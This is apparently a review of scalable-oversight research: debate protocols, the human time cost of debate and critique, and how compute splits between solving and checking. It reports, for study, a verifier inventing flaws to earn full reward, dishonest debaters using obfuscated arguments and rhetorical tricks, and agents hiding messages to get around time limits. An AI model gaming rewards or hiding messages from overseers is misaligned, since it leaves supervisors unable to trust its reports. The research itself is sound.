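An honest Alice does better because she knows the answer to every subclaim. If Bob starts with a false estimate, he must either contradict himself in a later round or disagree with the person at the end. The available reward grows each round, so Alice wins more when Bob's error is exposed than she lost earlier.

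### The arguments that qualify

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most published studies on it support it. If two thirds support it, about a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and $\rho$ is about 4. If 50 out of 99 support it, one wrong study is enough, and $\rho$ is 50. For a proof in which all 99 steps must hold, $\rho$ is 99, and debate offers no advantage over checking every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a computer proof checker for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that rest on several pieces of uncertain evidence.

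Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice, on average, when her argument is unstable, but honest debaters with delicate arguments lose too. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe stability as a requirement for usefulness and not for safety. Commenting on their post, Barnes praised the mathematics but said that it should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, since it had always been possible to reject every argument that might hide a flaw. The hard part is to accept sound arguments that are long and delicate while rejecting dishonest ones that look the same. Irving agreed, and hoped for more debate experiments with human participants and more datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments.

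The debaters also need similar abilities. Irving told another commenter that a stronger Alice could steer the debate with arguments Bob can't defend against. Two copies of one model would meet this condition at the start of training, but might not later if they learn separately.

### The price of Bob's estimates

Bob needs more computation than Alice. With $q$ subclaims per round, $d$ rounds, a problem of length $n$ and an allowed error of $\eta$ in the rewards, one debate takes

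$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^3}{\eta^2}\right)$$

calls to models like Alice. The exponential factor arises because Bob has to assign a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. With three subclaims, $q\,2^{3q}$ is 1,536. With ten, it is about 10.7 billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat $q$ as a small constant, which rules out feeding 99 studies into a single round.

The allowed error $\eta$ must also be small compared with the reward for honesty, which can be as low as $1/\rho^{d+1}$. With $\rho=4$ and five rounds, the reward can be as low as 1/4,096, which makes $1/\eta^2$ more than 16 million. These figures are factors in an upper bound, and a trained Bob might need far less.

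The amount of human judgement needed is no longer constant either. It takes about $\rho^d$ debates to produce a useful training signal, and each ends with a person judging one claim. With $\rho=4$ and five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates. If Bob picked among ten subclaims at random in each round, it would take about 100,000. A developer could reduce the number of human judgements by training a model to predict people's verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. They argued that this model would need less data than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

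The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but gives no practical way to find it. Its construction repeatedly compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. Training would have to find the strategy another way, and *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a first attempt, with a one-billion-parameter model, that did not reach the honest behaviour the theory predicts. The original theorem also contained an error in its definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected. The results here are from the corrected version of July 2026.

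### Letting Bob object to a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he randomly picks a subclaim to dispute, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument.

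Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the studies support her claim, when in fact there is no majority. At least a sixth of all the studies must then be ones that she has misreported as supporting it. That is a quarter of the studies she counts in her favour, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim. Through $d$ levels, his chance of reaching a flaw that a person can recognise is at least $\rho^{-d}$. To be nearly certain of catching the lie, the debaters need on the order of

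$$\rho^d\log n$$

runs. With 99 studies at each of five levels and $\rho=4$, the factor $\rho^d$ is about 1,000, while the full tree has 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

This protocol's guarantee covers each question separately, while prover-estimator debate works only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though they report no experiments.

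They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. If the best available argument has sensitivity $\rho$ at each of $d$ levels, such a protocol needs at least on the order of $\rho^d$ queries to that judgement to find a flawed subclaim. In this model the debaters can make these queries themselves by predicting what a person would say, so Bob can do the searching and bring the judge one flawed subclaim. The judge's work can stay small, but the debaters' search still grows exponentially with the argument's depth. To reduce that search further, a protocol would have to exploit some regularity in how people judge.

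### Doing without the second debater

Stability can also make the opponent unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. They instead have a single system prove to the judge that it carried out a computation correctly. Such proofs cannot work for every computation that consults human judgement, because the result may depend on every answer, and the judge would then have to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore require the result to stay the same when up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers is wrong.

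In their most efficient protocol for this case, the judge asks people on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ questions. If the result survives errors in 1% of the answers, the judge needs roughly a hundred questions, up to a constant factor, however many the full computation would have asked. The guarantee holds against a dishonest system with realistic limits on its computation, but not against one with unlimited computation. Removing Bob saves the computation he would have spent looking for the flaw, but the judge has to sample many answers, whereas a debate with cross-examination needs at most one when people's answers are fixed.

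## How much human time do critique and debate take?

A person can read and judge a short AI debate in about ten minutes. In recent experiments, debate made people right more often, but they were still wrong in 30% to 42% of cases. Reviewers who receive a list of suspected flaws can work faster, or find more flaws in the same time. When people write all the critiques themselves, each verdict is more reliable, but they reach fewer correct verdicts per hour of work. Human time matters because developers can't get more of it by buying more compute.

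### Eleven minutes for a debate

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, for example, that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The judges gave verdicts before and after three rounds of argument, in which they could question the AI systems.

| | Sessions | Time per claim | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
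|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 448 | about 11 minutes | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate | 448 | about 11 minutes | 63.2% | 70.1% |

Judges' final accuracy was ten points higher with debate than with consultancy for the same 11 minutes, but the two groups of judges differed. Rahman and colleagues picked 51 of the 68 consultancy judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This selection and the judges' earlier practice may account for part of the difference in accuracy.

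At 11 minutes each, 100 debates take a judge about 18 hours, and seven more of the judge's final verdicts are correct than of the first guesses. Each additional correct verdict takes about 2 hours and 40 minutes, which is a slight overestimate because the 11 minutes include making the first guess.

A larger experiment used shorter debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed the verdicts of 507 people on statements about technologies most of them knew little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. The researchers limited each debater to three turns of at most 100 words to hold the judges' attention. A debate was therefore at most 600 words long, which takes less than two and a half minutes to read at the 252 words a minute used in the earlier hour-long example.

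Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Consultancy still raised judges' confidence more than debate did. Debate's 16-point gain is less impressive when compared with random guessing, since the final accuracy was only about 8 points above the 50% expected by chance. About half of the judges had started with a false belief about the general topic, which pulled their first answers below chance.

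A debate would save time if reading it also helped a judge with related questions. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking some judges a different question on the same topic as the debate they had read. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

Rhetoric can sway judges even when they read carefully. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read a six-turn debate about who committed a crime in a detective story. The session was meant to last 15 minutes, including instructions, a practice round and questionnaires. Judges had to wait before moving on from each turn, and the researchers excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. When one side used a rhetorical trick, verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

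The tricks were padding, jargon, logical fallacies and repeated emphasis on an early piece of information. Padding had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, though the estimate was too uncertain to be significant on its own. If the effect is real, a debater can gain votes by taking more of the judge's time. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one of six language models, so tricks not selected this way would probably have less effect.

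Judges' focus may matter as much as their reading time. Among the 242 judges who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other considerations, such as motive. This is only a correlation, and some stories may have had clearer physical evidence than others.

### Earlier debates about a hidden text

Early experiments gave judges even less to read. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who had not read a whole passage saw one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments. In both studies, judges performed about as well without the arguments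 as with them.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the judges decide how long to continue. The debaters were people, most of them from a university debating team. They had read a short story of about 27,700 characters, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. To discourage long sessions, the researchers scored each judge by

$$\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

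where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A further round was worthwhile only if the judge expected it to add more than 0.05 to the first term.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Characters of argument per round | 1,319 | 1,004 |
| Average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

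In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges had only about a tenth less argument to read in a debate than in a consultancy. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average characters per round gives about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy. The paper describes debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds, but debaters wrote more in each round.

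These figures measure length rather than time. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words, which would take four minutes to read at 252 words a minute, but that leaves out the time judges spent writing comments and working out what to ask. Participants could take their turns whenever they liked, so the time from start to finish would be a poor guide to the judge's effort.

A judge who gave each answer a 50% chance and stopped immediately would have scored −1, which is better than the average consultancy score. By this measure, consultancy was not worth the judge's attention, even though it led to the right answer 74% of the time. This result depends on the per-round penalty the researchers chose and on a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

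Stopping debates early to save time also caused errors. In a third of the debates with a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before the debaters could respond to the judge's latest reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, and both took about four rounds. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence and was poor at defending wrong answers, which made a dishonest consultant easy to catch.

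*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported stronger results with AI debaters the next year. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate and 60% of the time without one. Letting the judges comment between rounds made little difference to their accuracy, so a supervisor could probably save time by not commenting. The gain from debate was much larger than in the experiments of 2025 and 2026, possibly because here, too, only the debaters had the text.

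### Reviewing with a list of suspected flaws

The largest time saving comes from a study of scientific reviewing. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks the claims in a research paper, sometimes by running the paper's experiments. Ten graduate students reviewed 36 papers under three conditions, with a different student reviewing the paper in each condition. The review times include reading the AI report and checking its evidence.

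| Help | Minutes per paper | Known issues found | Minutes per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 5.6 | 17.1 |
| Report from Codex, a general AI agent | 33.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Report from FactReview | 24.8 | 9.4 | 2.6 |

Students found more issues with FactReview's report than without it, and took about a quarter of the time. By contrast, the developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues took longer with a perfect list of faults than with no list. One possible reason is that a reviewer with a good report doesn't need to read all of a long paper closely, whereas the developers were reviewing small programs that they probably read in full anyway. The number of issues found also doesn't measure how many problems the students missed because the report left them out.

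False alarms use up some of the time saved. If each reported flaw takes $V$ minutes to check and a share $p$ of the reports are right, each real flaw costs

$$\frac{V}{p}$$

minutes of checking. When the students checked findings that no human reviewer had made, they accepted 84.6% of FactReview's and 72.9% of Codex's. At those rates, a reviewer makes about 1.18 checks for each accepted finding from FactReview and 1.37 for each one from Codex. The cost is higher if an invented flaw takes longer to dismiss than a real one takes to confirm.

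In the 2024 study of code by McAleese and colleagues, the time people spent mainly helped to remove false alarms. Contractors working with the AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues also warn that an invented bug can lead a reviewer into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided, which is worse than losing the minutes spent checking it.

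In an earlier experiment, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and colleagues, 2022), people who saw a model's critiques of an answer reported more flaws, including serious ones, than people without help. They also took slightly longer, because they had more critiques to write. They edited 15.3% of the model's critiques they used.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court filings met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who has not responded. AI assistance raised accuracy by 6% and cut the time spent on each requirement by more than 25%. Participants had ten minutes per case, while court staff usually take about four. When time ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore come from assisted reviewers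 finishing more requirements in time, which would matter in any workplace where unchecked items count as approved.

The fastest kind of help may not be the best. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust, though weighing evidence presumably takes longer than reading a verdict. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to help judges who know that an AI system is usually, but not always, right.

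Jain and colleagues combined human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence and got better results than from using either alone. This suggests that sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure could save human time. That approach would fail where the AI is confident but wrong.

### Minutes per correct verdict

If a method takes $t$ minutes of human work per case and is right with probability $a$, each correct verdict takes an average of $t/a$ minutes. Wen and colleagues report both numbers for every stage of their experiment with critiques of critiques. When people did all the work, a verdict on two critiques required five people: two to answer, two to criticise and one to decide. Some questions went through another level. The table shows the sum of everyone's average minutes on school mathematics.

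| Method | Human minutes per case | Accuracy | Minutes per correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 14.6 | 66.3% | 22 |
| Two answers, one critique | 43.8 | 82.5% | 53 |
| Critique of two critiques | 73.9 | 90.6% | 82 |
| One further level | 103.5 | 93.8% | 110 |
| Vote among five answers | 72.9 | 81.8% | 89 |
| Vote among seven answers | 102.1 | 85.9% | 119 |

Critique made verdicts more accurate but slower to produce. Ten hours of work produce about 41 single answers, of which 27 are right and 14 wrong. The same ten hours spent on critiques of critiques produce about eight verdicts, with fewer than one wrong on average.

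Critique was still a better use of extra human time than voting. On all five of Wen and colleagues' tests, five people who built on one another's work were right more often than the majority vote of five people who worked alone. The difference ranged from 1.6 to 8.8 percentage points, though 1.6 points is only one question in 64. Most experiments with groups of language models found the opposite.

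Minutes per correct verdict is a poor guide on its own, because it favours guessing. Someone who picks one of four options in a second will be right a quarter of the time, at a cost of four seconds per correct verdict. To decide whether a slower method is worthwhile, a supervisor needs the cost of each additional correct verdict,

$$\frac{t_2-t_1}{a_2-a_1}$$

On the mathematics test, replacing one answer with two answers and a critique takes about 3 hours of human time per additional correct verdict. The next level takes about 6 hours, and the one after that nearly 16. The first critique is therefore worthwhile if a mistake would take more than 3 hours to fix. For a decision about whether a program is safe to run, even 16 hours might be worthwhile.

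### Several judges for one debate

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several people judge a debate better than one. They sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 62.5% of the time and a vote weighted by each judge's confidence 65.3%, compared with about 59% for individual verdicts across the experiments that supplied these judges.

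A single judge therefore has to read about 1.7 debates for each correct verdict, while a weighted vote takes 4.6 readings. Another option is to keep only confident verdicts. When Carro and colleagues discarded every verdict with a confidence below 85 out of 100, accuracy rose to 75%, but only 27.6% of verdicts remained. This takes 4.8 readings per correct verdict and leaves most cases undecided.

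Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Groups of two to four talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator to open and close the session. Each group's discussion took 9 to 50 person-minutes, including the coordinator's time.

### When AI writes the earlier critiques

Human critique takes a lot of time mainly because many people have to work on each case. If AI systems write the answers and the lower-level critiques, a person only has to do the last step. Wen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B on harder mathematics questions, which the model answered better than the human participants did.

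| What the person read | Human minutes | Accuracy | Minutes per correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 23.2 | 43.8% | 53 |
| Two AI answers | 25.4 | 68.8% | 37 |
| AI answers and critiques | 21.3 | 70.3% | 30 |
| One further level of AI critique | 22.9 | 65.6% | 35 |

The nominal limit was 20 minutes per question, but Wen and colleagues enforced it only over whole batches, so averages could exceed it. People were more accurate and produced more correct verdicts per hour with AI critiques than alone. The third level brought no further benefit.

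A supervisor could also accept the model's first answer, which takes no human time and was right 63.3% of the time. A person who read the answers and critiques spent 21 minutes to gain seven percentage points over that, or about five hours per additional correct verdict. On an English test, people who read the same kind of material took 15.5 minutes and were right 64.1% of the time, slightly less often than the model's first answers. With another level of critique, they took 16.9 minutes and were right 71.9% of the time. Wen and colleagues left out questions that the models always answered correctly, but a reviewer of ordinary work cannot do that and would spend some of those minutes on answers that needed no correction.

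## Can extra compute make up for the lost thinking time?

Extra compute can make up for most of the lost thinking time when copies of an agent can work on different parts of a task at once. When each step depends on the one before, more copies help very little, and the agent needs a later deadline or a faster processor. Separate critics and short summaries reduce the loss on both kinds of task, but someone still has to read the critiques and summaries.

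### Giving each agent more time

In the earlier hour-long discussion among three agents, each agent spent 32 minutes reading, criticising, replying and voting. Extending the deadline to 92 minutes would give each agent a full hour to think, but it would delay the answer by 32 minutes and raise total compute from 180 agent-minutes to 276. With five agents, the deadline would have to move to 122 minutes.

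Whether extra compute can make up for lost thinking time depends on why the time is limited. In an online discussion of factored cognition, the idea of answering hard questions through many short pieces of thinking, one participant argued that time limits are usually meant to save money rather than make the system safer. A developer who needs a billion training examples can collect them more easily if each takes a person ten minutes rather than a thousand days. The limit only has to leave a person time for useful work after taking in the background. The participant thought it mattered more for safety that an agent tries only to answer the question and hides no messages in its answer, because agents could use hidden messages to get around a time limit anyway.

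If that is right, a developer with enough money can remove the limit. But the same participant warned that a model trained on ten minutes of human thought might not behave as expected when it runs for much longer, because long thinking could lead to states of mind that the training examples never covered. Multiplication extends safely to longer problems because they repeat the steps of shorter ones, but nobody knows whether human thought works that way. An extra 32 minutes is a small extension by comparison, but a developer would still have to test whether the slower agent is reliable.

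Language models also run out of context. When Ferreira and colleagues gave each of three agents about 40,000 tokens to think, the prompts in the third round reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens. The window held 131,072, so the agents had at most about 31,000 tokens left for an answer. A single agent can hit the same limit. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs within 128,000 tokens. On hard problems, the model could often identify flaws in its proof but had no room left to repair them. The researchers started new attempts from the previous proof and the model's own list of its flaws. Proofs improved as the limit on successive attempts rose to eight, but each attempt had to wait for the previous one to finish.

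Extra thinking tokens also help less as the budget grows. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) varied how much two models could think per call in a method that combines several drafts into a shared summary. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66.9% with 8,192 thinking tokens per call, 84.4% with twice as many and 87.7% with three times as many. For o3-mini, the scores were 82.9%, 84.8% and 83.5%. The researchers could raise only the maximum length of o3-mini's responses, so the model may not have used the extra tokens.

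### Handing criticism to separate agents

If other copies do the criticising and voting, each author only has to read the critiques of its own proposal and reply to them. In the hour-long example, this takes 8 minutes instead of 32 and leaves 52 for thinking. But a critic can't start until the proposal exists, and then needs 6 minutes to read it and 5 to write a critique. Allowing for the reply and a two-minute vote, the author has to finish its proposal by minute 39. It can keep thinking while it waits for the critics, but they won't have checked any changes it makes then.

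The author therefore gains 11 minutes on top of the original 28 before its proposal is due. With two critics for each of the three authors, and three more copies to read the proposals and vote, the group uses at least 306 agent-minutes instead of 180.

Separate critics may also be better at finding flaws than a model checking its own work. Shao and colleagues found that when they asked their proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The model could improve the proof when given the verifier's comments. Training reduced its weakness at self-assessment. After training in which about a quarter of its reward depended on how accurately it assessed its own work, the model became good at picking out the best of its own proofs.

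An author who has to read and answer false objections loses some of the time that the critics saved. In training, the verifier could get the maximum reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score, even if it invented the flaw it reported. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real. By that model's ratings, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1.

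The critiques can also be split among copies of the author. In the largest searches by Shao and colleagues, every round paired each of 64 proofs with eight verifier reports. A separate call rewrote the proof in response to each report, which produced 512 new proofs. Each call had to read only one report, but the eight rewrites of a proof fixed different flaws, and the search had to choose among them in later rounds.

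### More copies on work that divides

One participant in a discussion of HCH gave the example of choosing where to buy a house. Suppose there are 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and every neighbourhood has 20 features worth checking. At ten minutes per feature, one person would need 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. 120,000 copies of that person could check every feature in ten minutes. Other copies could combine the results for each neighbourhood in another ten minutes, then compare neighbourhoods in pairs, keeping the better one each time. Thirteen rounds of comparisons would reduce the 6,000 neighbourhoods to one, so at ten minutes a round the whole decision would take two and a half hours.

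Losing half an hour of thinking to critique hardly matters on a task like this, because the builder can give each copy a smaller part. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) worked out when this is possible for language models that each see a different part of the input. The table shows their results for three kinds of task, with examples from the program that might leak a password. $N$ is the length of the input, $w$ is the number of agents, and $k$ is the number of links in a chain of facts. The entries leave out constant factors.

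| Task | Example | Elapsed time | Total compute | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact | Where does the program open its log file? | constant | $w$ | constant |
| Tracking a changing state | Is logging on or off after all the lines that switch it? | $N/w+\log w$ | $N$ | $w$ |
| Following a chain of facts | Which function calls the function that calls the logger? | $k$ | $wk$ | $k$ |

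Adding agents saves a lot of time only when they track a changing state. Suppose each line in a million lines of code either switches logging on or off or leaves it unchanged. A thousand agents can each work out the overall effect of a thousand lines, then combine their results in pairs over ten rounds. This takes about 1,010 steps instead of a million, with roughly the same total compute.

A single agent can find one fact quickly, since a language model can scan all the text in its window at once. Extra agents only let the group search more text. To follow a chain, however, the agents must find each link before they know what to look for next, so a chain of 20 links scattered across the program takes about 20 rounds whether the group has ten agents or ten thousand.

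Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also proved that a group can't substantially reduce elapsed time without exchanging more messages as the input grows. Independent voting is therefore a poor substitute for cooperation on some tasks, such as deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. If agents each read the whole string, reason for only about $\log N$ steps and then vote, it would take exponentially many agents to get the right answer. $N$ agents that pass partial results up a tree can do it in the same number of steps.

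In experiments with Llama 3.3 70B, passing partial results up a tree was consistently more accurate than voting on this task, and the gap widened as the string got longer. The models sometimes repeated the question and explained the procedure before answering, which added tokens to their exchanges. Elapsed time began to rise slightly again when there were very many messages.

Kim and colleagues found a similar divide in teams of agents working on tasks together, which did far better than a single agent at financial analysis and far worse at crafting objects in Minecraft. On web research, where agents can search in different places at once, group discussion beat a single agent by 9.2%.

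### When each step needs the last

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) illustrates the limit on parallel work with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of reasoning. Many easy puzzles may take as much total compute as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

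Amdahl's law, which the paper cites, puts a number on this limit. If a share $s$ of the work has to happen in sequence and $n$ agents divide the rest evenly, the work goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/n}$$

Suppose an agent needs 60 minutes for a proof, and 40 of those minutes go to steps that each depend on the result of the previous one. Then $s$ is two thirds, and adding copies of the agent can speed up the proof by a factor of at most 1.5, which still leaves 40 minutes of work. If critique leaves each agent only 28 minutes, extra copies can't make up the missing 12 minutes.

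However, they can sometimes start a later step early by guessing the result of the one before it. Suppose the proof passes through a halfway result with only ten possible values. Ten copies can each assume a different value and work out the second half while another copy works out the first, so the group has its answer after 20 minutes. Similarly, agents can divide up the logging task because a switch has only two positions. Each agent can work out what its lines do in either case without waiting to learn the starting position. But if the halfway result is a page of reasoning, there are far too many possible pages to guess this way.

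Formally, Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of reasonable size can solve it in a number of steps that grows only as a power of $\log N$. They argue that predicting the motion of many colliding bodies and answering mathematical questions are inherently serial. Their argument relies on the widely held but unproven assumption that some problems with fast sequential solutions have no fast parallel ones. It also concerns the hardest cases of each problem. Most cases in practice might be easy to divide among agents, or a rough answer that agents can compute in parallel might be good enough.

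### Summaries and the cost of getting up to speed

Agents can also save reading time by exchanging summaries instead of full transcripts. Madaan and colleagues had a model write several drafts in parallel, condense them into a short shared summary, and start the next round from the summary alone, a method they call "compressed debate". In the invented example for Nguyen and colleagues' formula, a shared summary of 250 tokens would leave each of the eight agents 1,550 tokens to think instead of 50.

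In one comparison on the 2024 AIME, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.4% when it refined a single answer 17 times and 90.6% when it wrote parallel drafts and summarised them. Both methods used 442,000 tokens in total, but the parallel method needed only 172,000 in sequence, which suggests that it could finish in well under half the time. Across all the settings tested on that model, refining one answer gave the best accuracy for a given total number of tokens, because it discards no drafts.

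How well the method works depends on what is in the summary. When Madaan and colleagues passed on only wrong drafts, accuracy fell sharply, especially for o3-mini, which seemed worse at noticing the mistakes. With the largest budget on the 2025 AIME, o3-mini scored 83.5% when it read a written summary of all the drafts and 72.1% when it read two drafts picked at random. Further training that included reading several drafts and writing a better answer also raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 65.8% to 70.4%.

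Competition problems are a favourable case because a new agent can quickly read the question and a few short solutions. In research, a newcomer may have to learn a field first. One participant in a discussion of HCH compared its members to alchemists who can pass on their insights only through notes, and whose successors spend part of their lives learning what their predecessors knew. Members who live for 30 minutes would be far more constrained than those who live for 30 years. The participant thought a week might be long enough if catching up took only a day or two.

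To see why, let each worker have $T$ hours, of which $c$ go on catching up. Each then adds $T-c$ hours of new work. Suppose catching up takes 8 hours and a project needs 96 hours of new work:

| Hours per worker | Hours of new work each | Workers needed | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 3 | 120 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 192 |
| 10 | 2 | 48 | 480 |
| 9 | 1 | 96 | 864 |
| 8 or fewer | 0 | no number is enough | |

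Extra workers can make up for a shorter working time only if each worker has more time than it takes to catch up on the notes. A million workers with 30 minutes each would all stop partway through the notes. Critique makes this worse because it uses some of the time left after catching up. If catching up takes 8 hours, two hours of critique would reduce a 40-hour worker's new work from 32 hours to 30, but would leave a 10-hour worker with no time for new work.

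The table assumes that every worker has to learn everything. A defender of amplification replied that the group could divide the knowledge as well as the work. If a theory is that the world satisfies two conditions, one worker can learn about the first and another about the second. The defender argued that people can always divide knowledge they can write down formally, such as calculus, because intuition only helps them reach conclusions faster than they would through formal steps.

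A critic doubted that this would work for creative science and engineering, where progress on one line of thought changes how promising the others look. The critic could easily imagine a scientist spending a week catching up on earlier work, then leaving without adding anything. The defender asked for examples of understanding that people could not split among short-lived workers, but called it an open question whether the approach would work. The experiments with summaries of competition problems don't settle the question, because one agent could read all the relevant material in a single call.

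### Should the compute go to solving or checking?

A developer with a limited budget can use it to produce more answers or to check the answers it already has. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal compute. A model wrote $S$ solutions, and separate calls then checked each solution $V$ times. The solution with the highest average rating won. If a check takes $\lambda$ times as many tokens as a solution, the cost is

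$$C=S(1+\lambda V)$$

Each check by the trained checker took twice as much compute as a solution ($\lambda=2$), so a single solution with 32 checks used as much as 65 unchecked solutions. Independent voting was therefore the better choice on a small compute budget. With Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, checking needed eight times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. An earlier method of comparison counted only the solutions, which made checking appear to need a quarter of the compute that voting did.

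Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions because it can only choose the most popular answer. A checker can pick out a right answer that few of the solutions reached, so it helped most on hard problems. On a harder competition than the one used for training, checking almost doubled the success rate, though it took 256 times as much compute. A model trained to check matched an untrained one's accuracy using as little as a sixteenth of the compute.

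Singhi and colleagues found that, as the compute budget $C$ increased, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to $C^{0.39}$. With a hundred times as much compute, it would therefore be best to generate about 14 times as many solutions and check each one about six times as often.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, tested fixed rules like this one on seven benchmarks and found none that worked everywhere. To see what limits checking, suppose a system picks at random among the answers that a checker accepts. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right, $\tau$ the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. However many answers the system produces, its chance of success on that question can't exceed

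$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+f(1-p)}$$

With $p=0.3$, $\tau=0.9$ and $f=0.2$, the system succeeds 27% of the time with one answer, 58% with four and 65.5% with ten. The limit is 65.9%, so answers beyond the tenth add almost nothing. A checker that accepted wrong answers half as often would raise the limit to 79%.

Repeating the same checks may not provide that better checker. On competition mathematics, Iyengar found that using the majority of nine AI verdicts instead of a single verdict changed success by no more than 0.3 percentage points. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote often confirmed the mistake. The judges' mistakes overlapped less on GPQA's hard science questions, where using nine verdicts raised success by 1.2 points when there were four candidate answers and by 4.8 points when there were 64.

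When each verdict took as much compute as an answer, using nine verdicts per answer was never the best choice. Always using one verdict per answer scored 2.6 points below the best split on GPQA but only 0.1 below it on mathematics. An adapted version of Singhi and colleagues' rule nearly matched the best split on mathematics and scored 1.2 points below it on GPQA.

Checking can even lower the success rate when there is no other answer to fall back on. On a set of software repairs, an AI agent's single attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time. Requiring a checker to approve the attempt first reduced the success rate to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct repairs.

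Iyengar proposes measuring the solver and the checker on a small set of questions with known answers, then calculating the best split between them. This came within 0.8 points of the best possible choice in every setting. The method is harder to use for scalable oversight, where the supervisor may not have a reliable set of correct answers. Measurements from easier questions could also mislead. On one programming benchmark, the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A developer who upgrades the solver would therefore have to measure the checker again.

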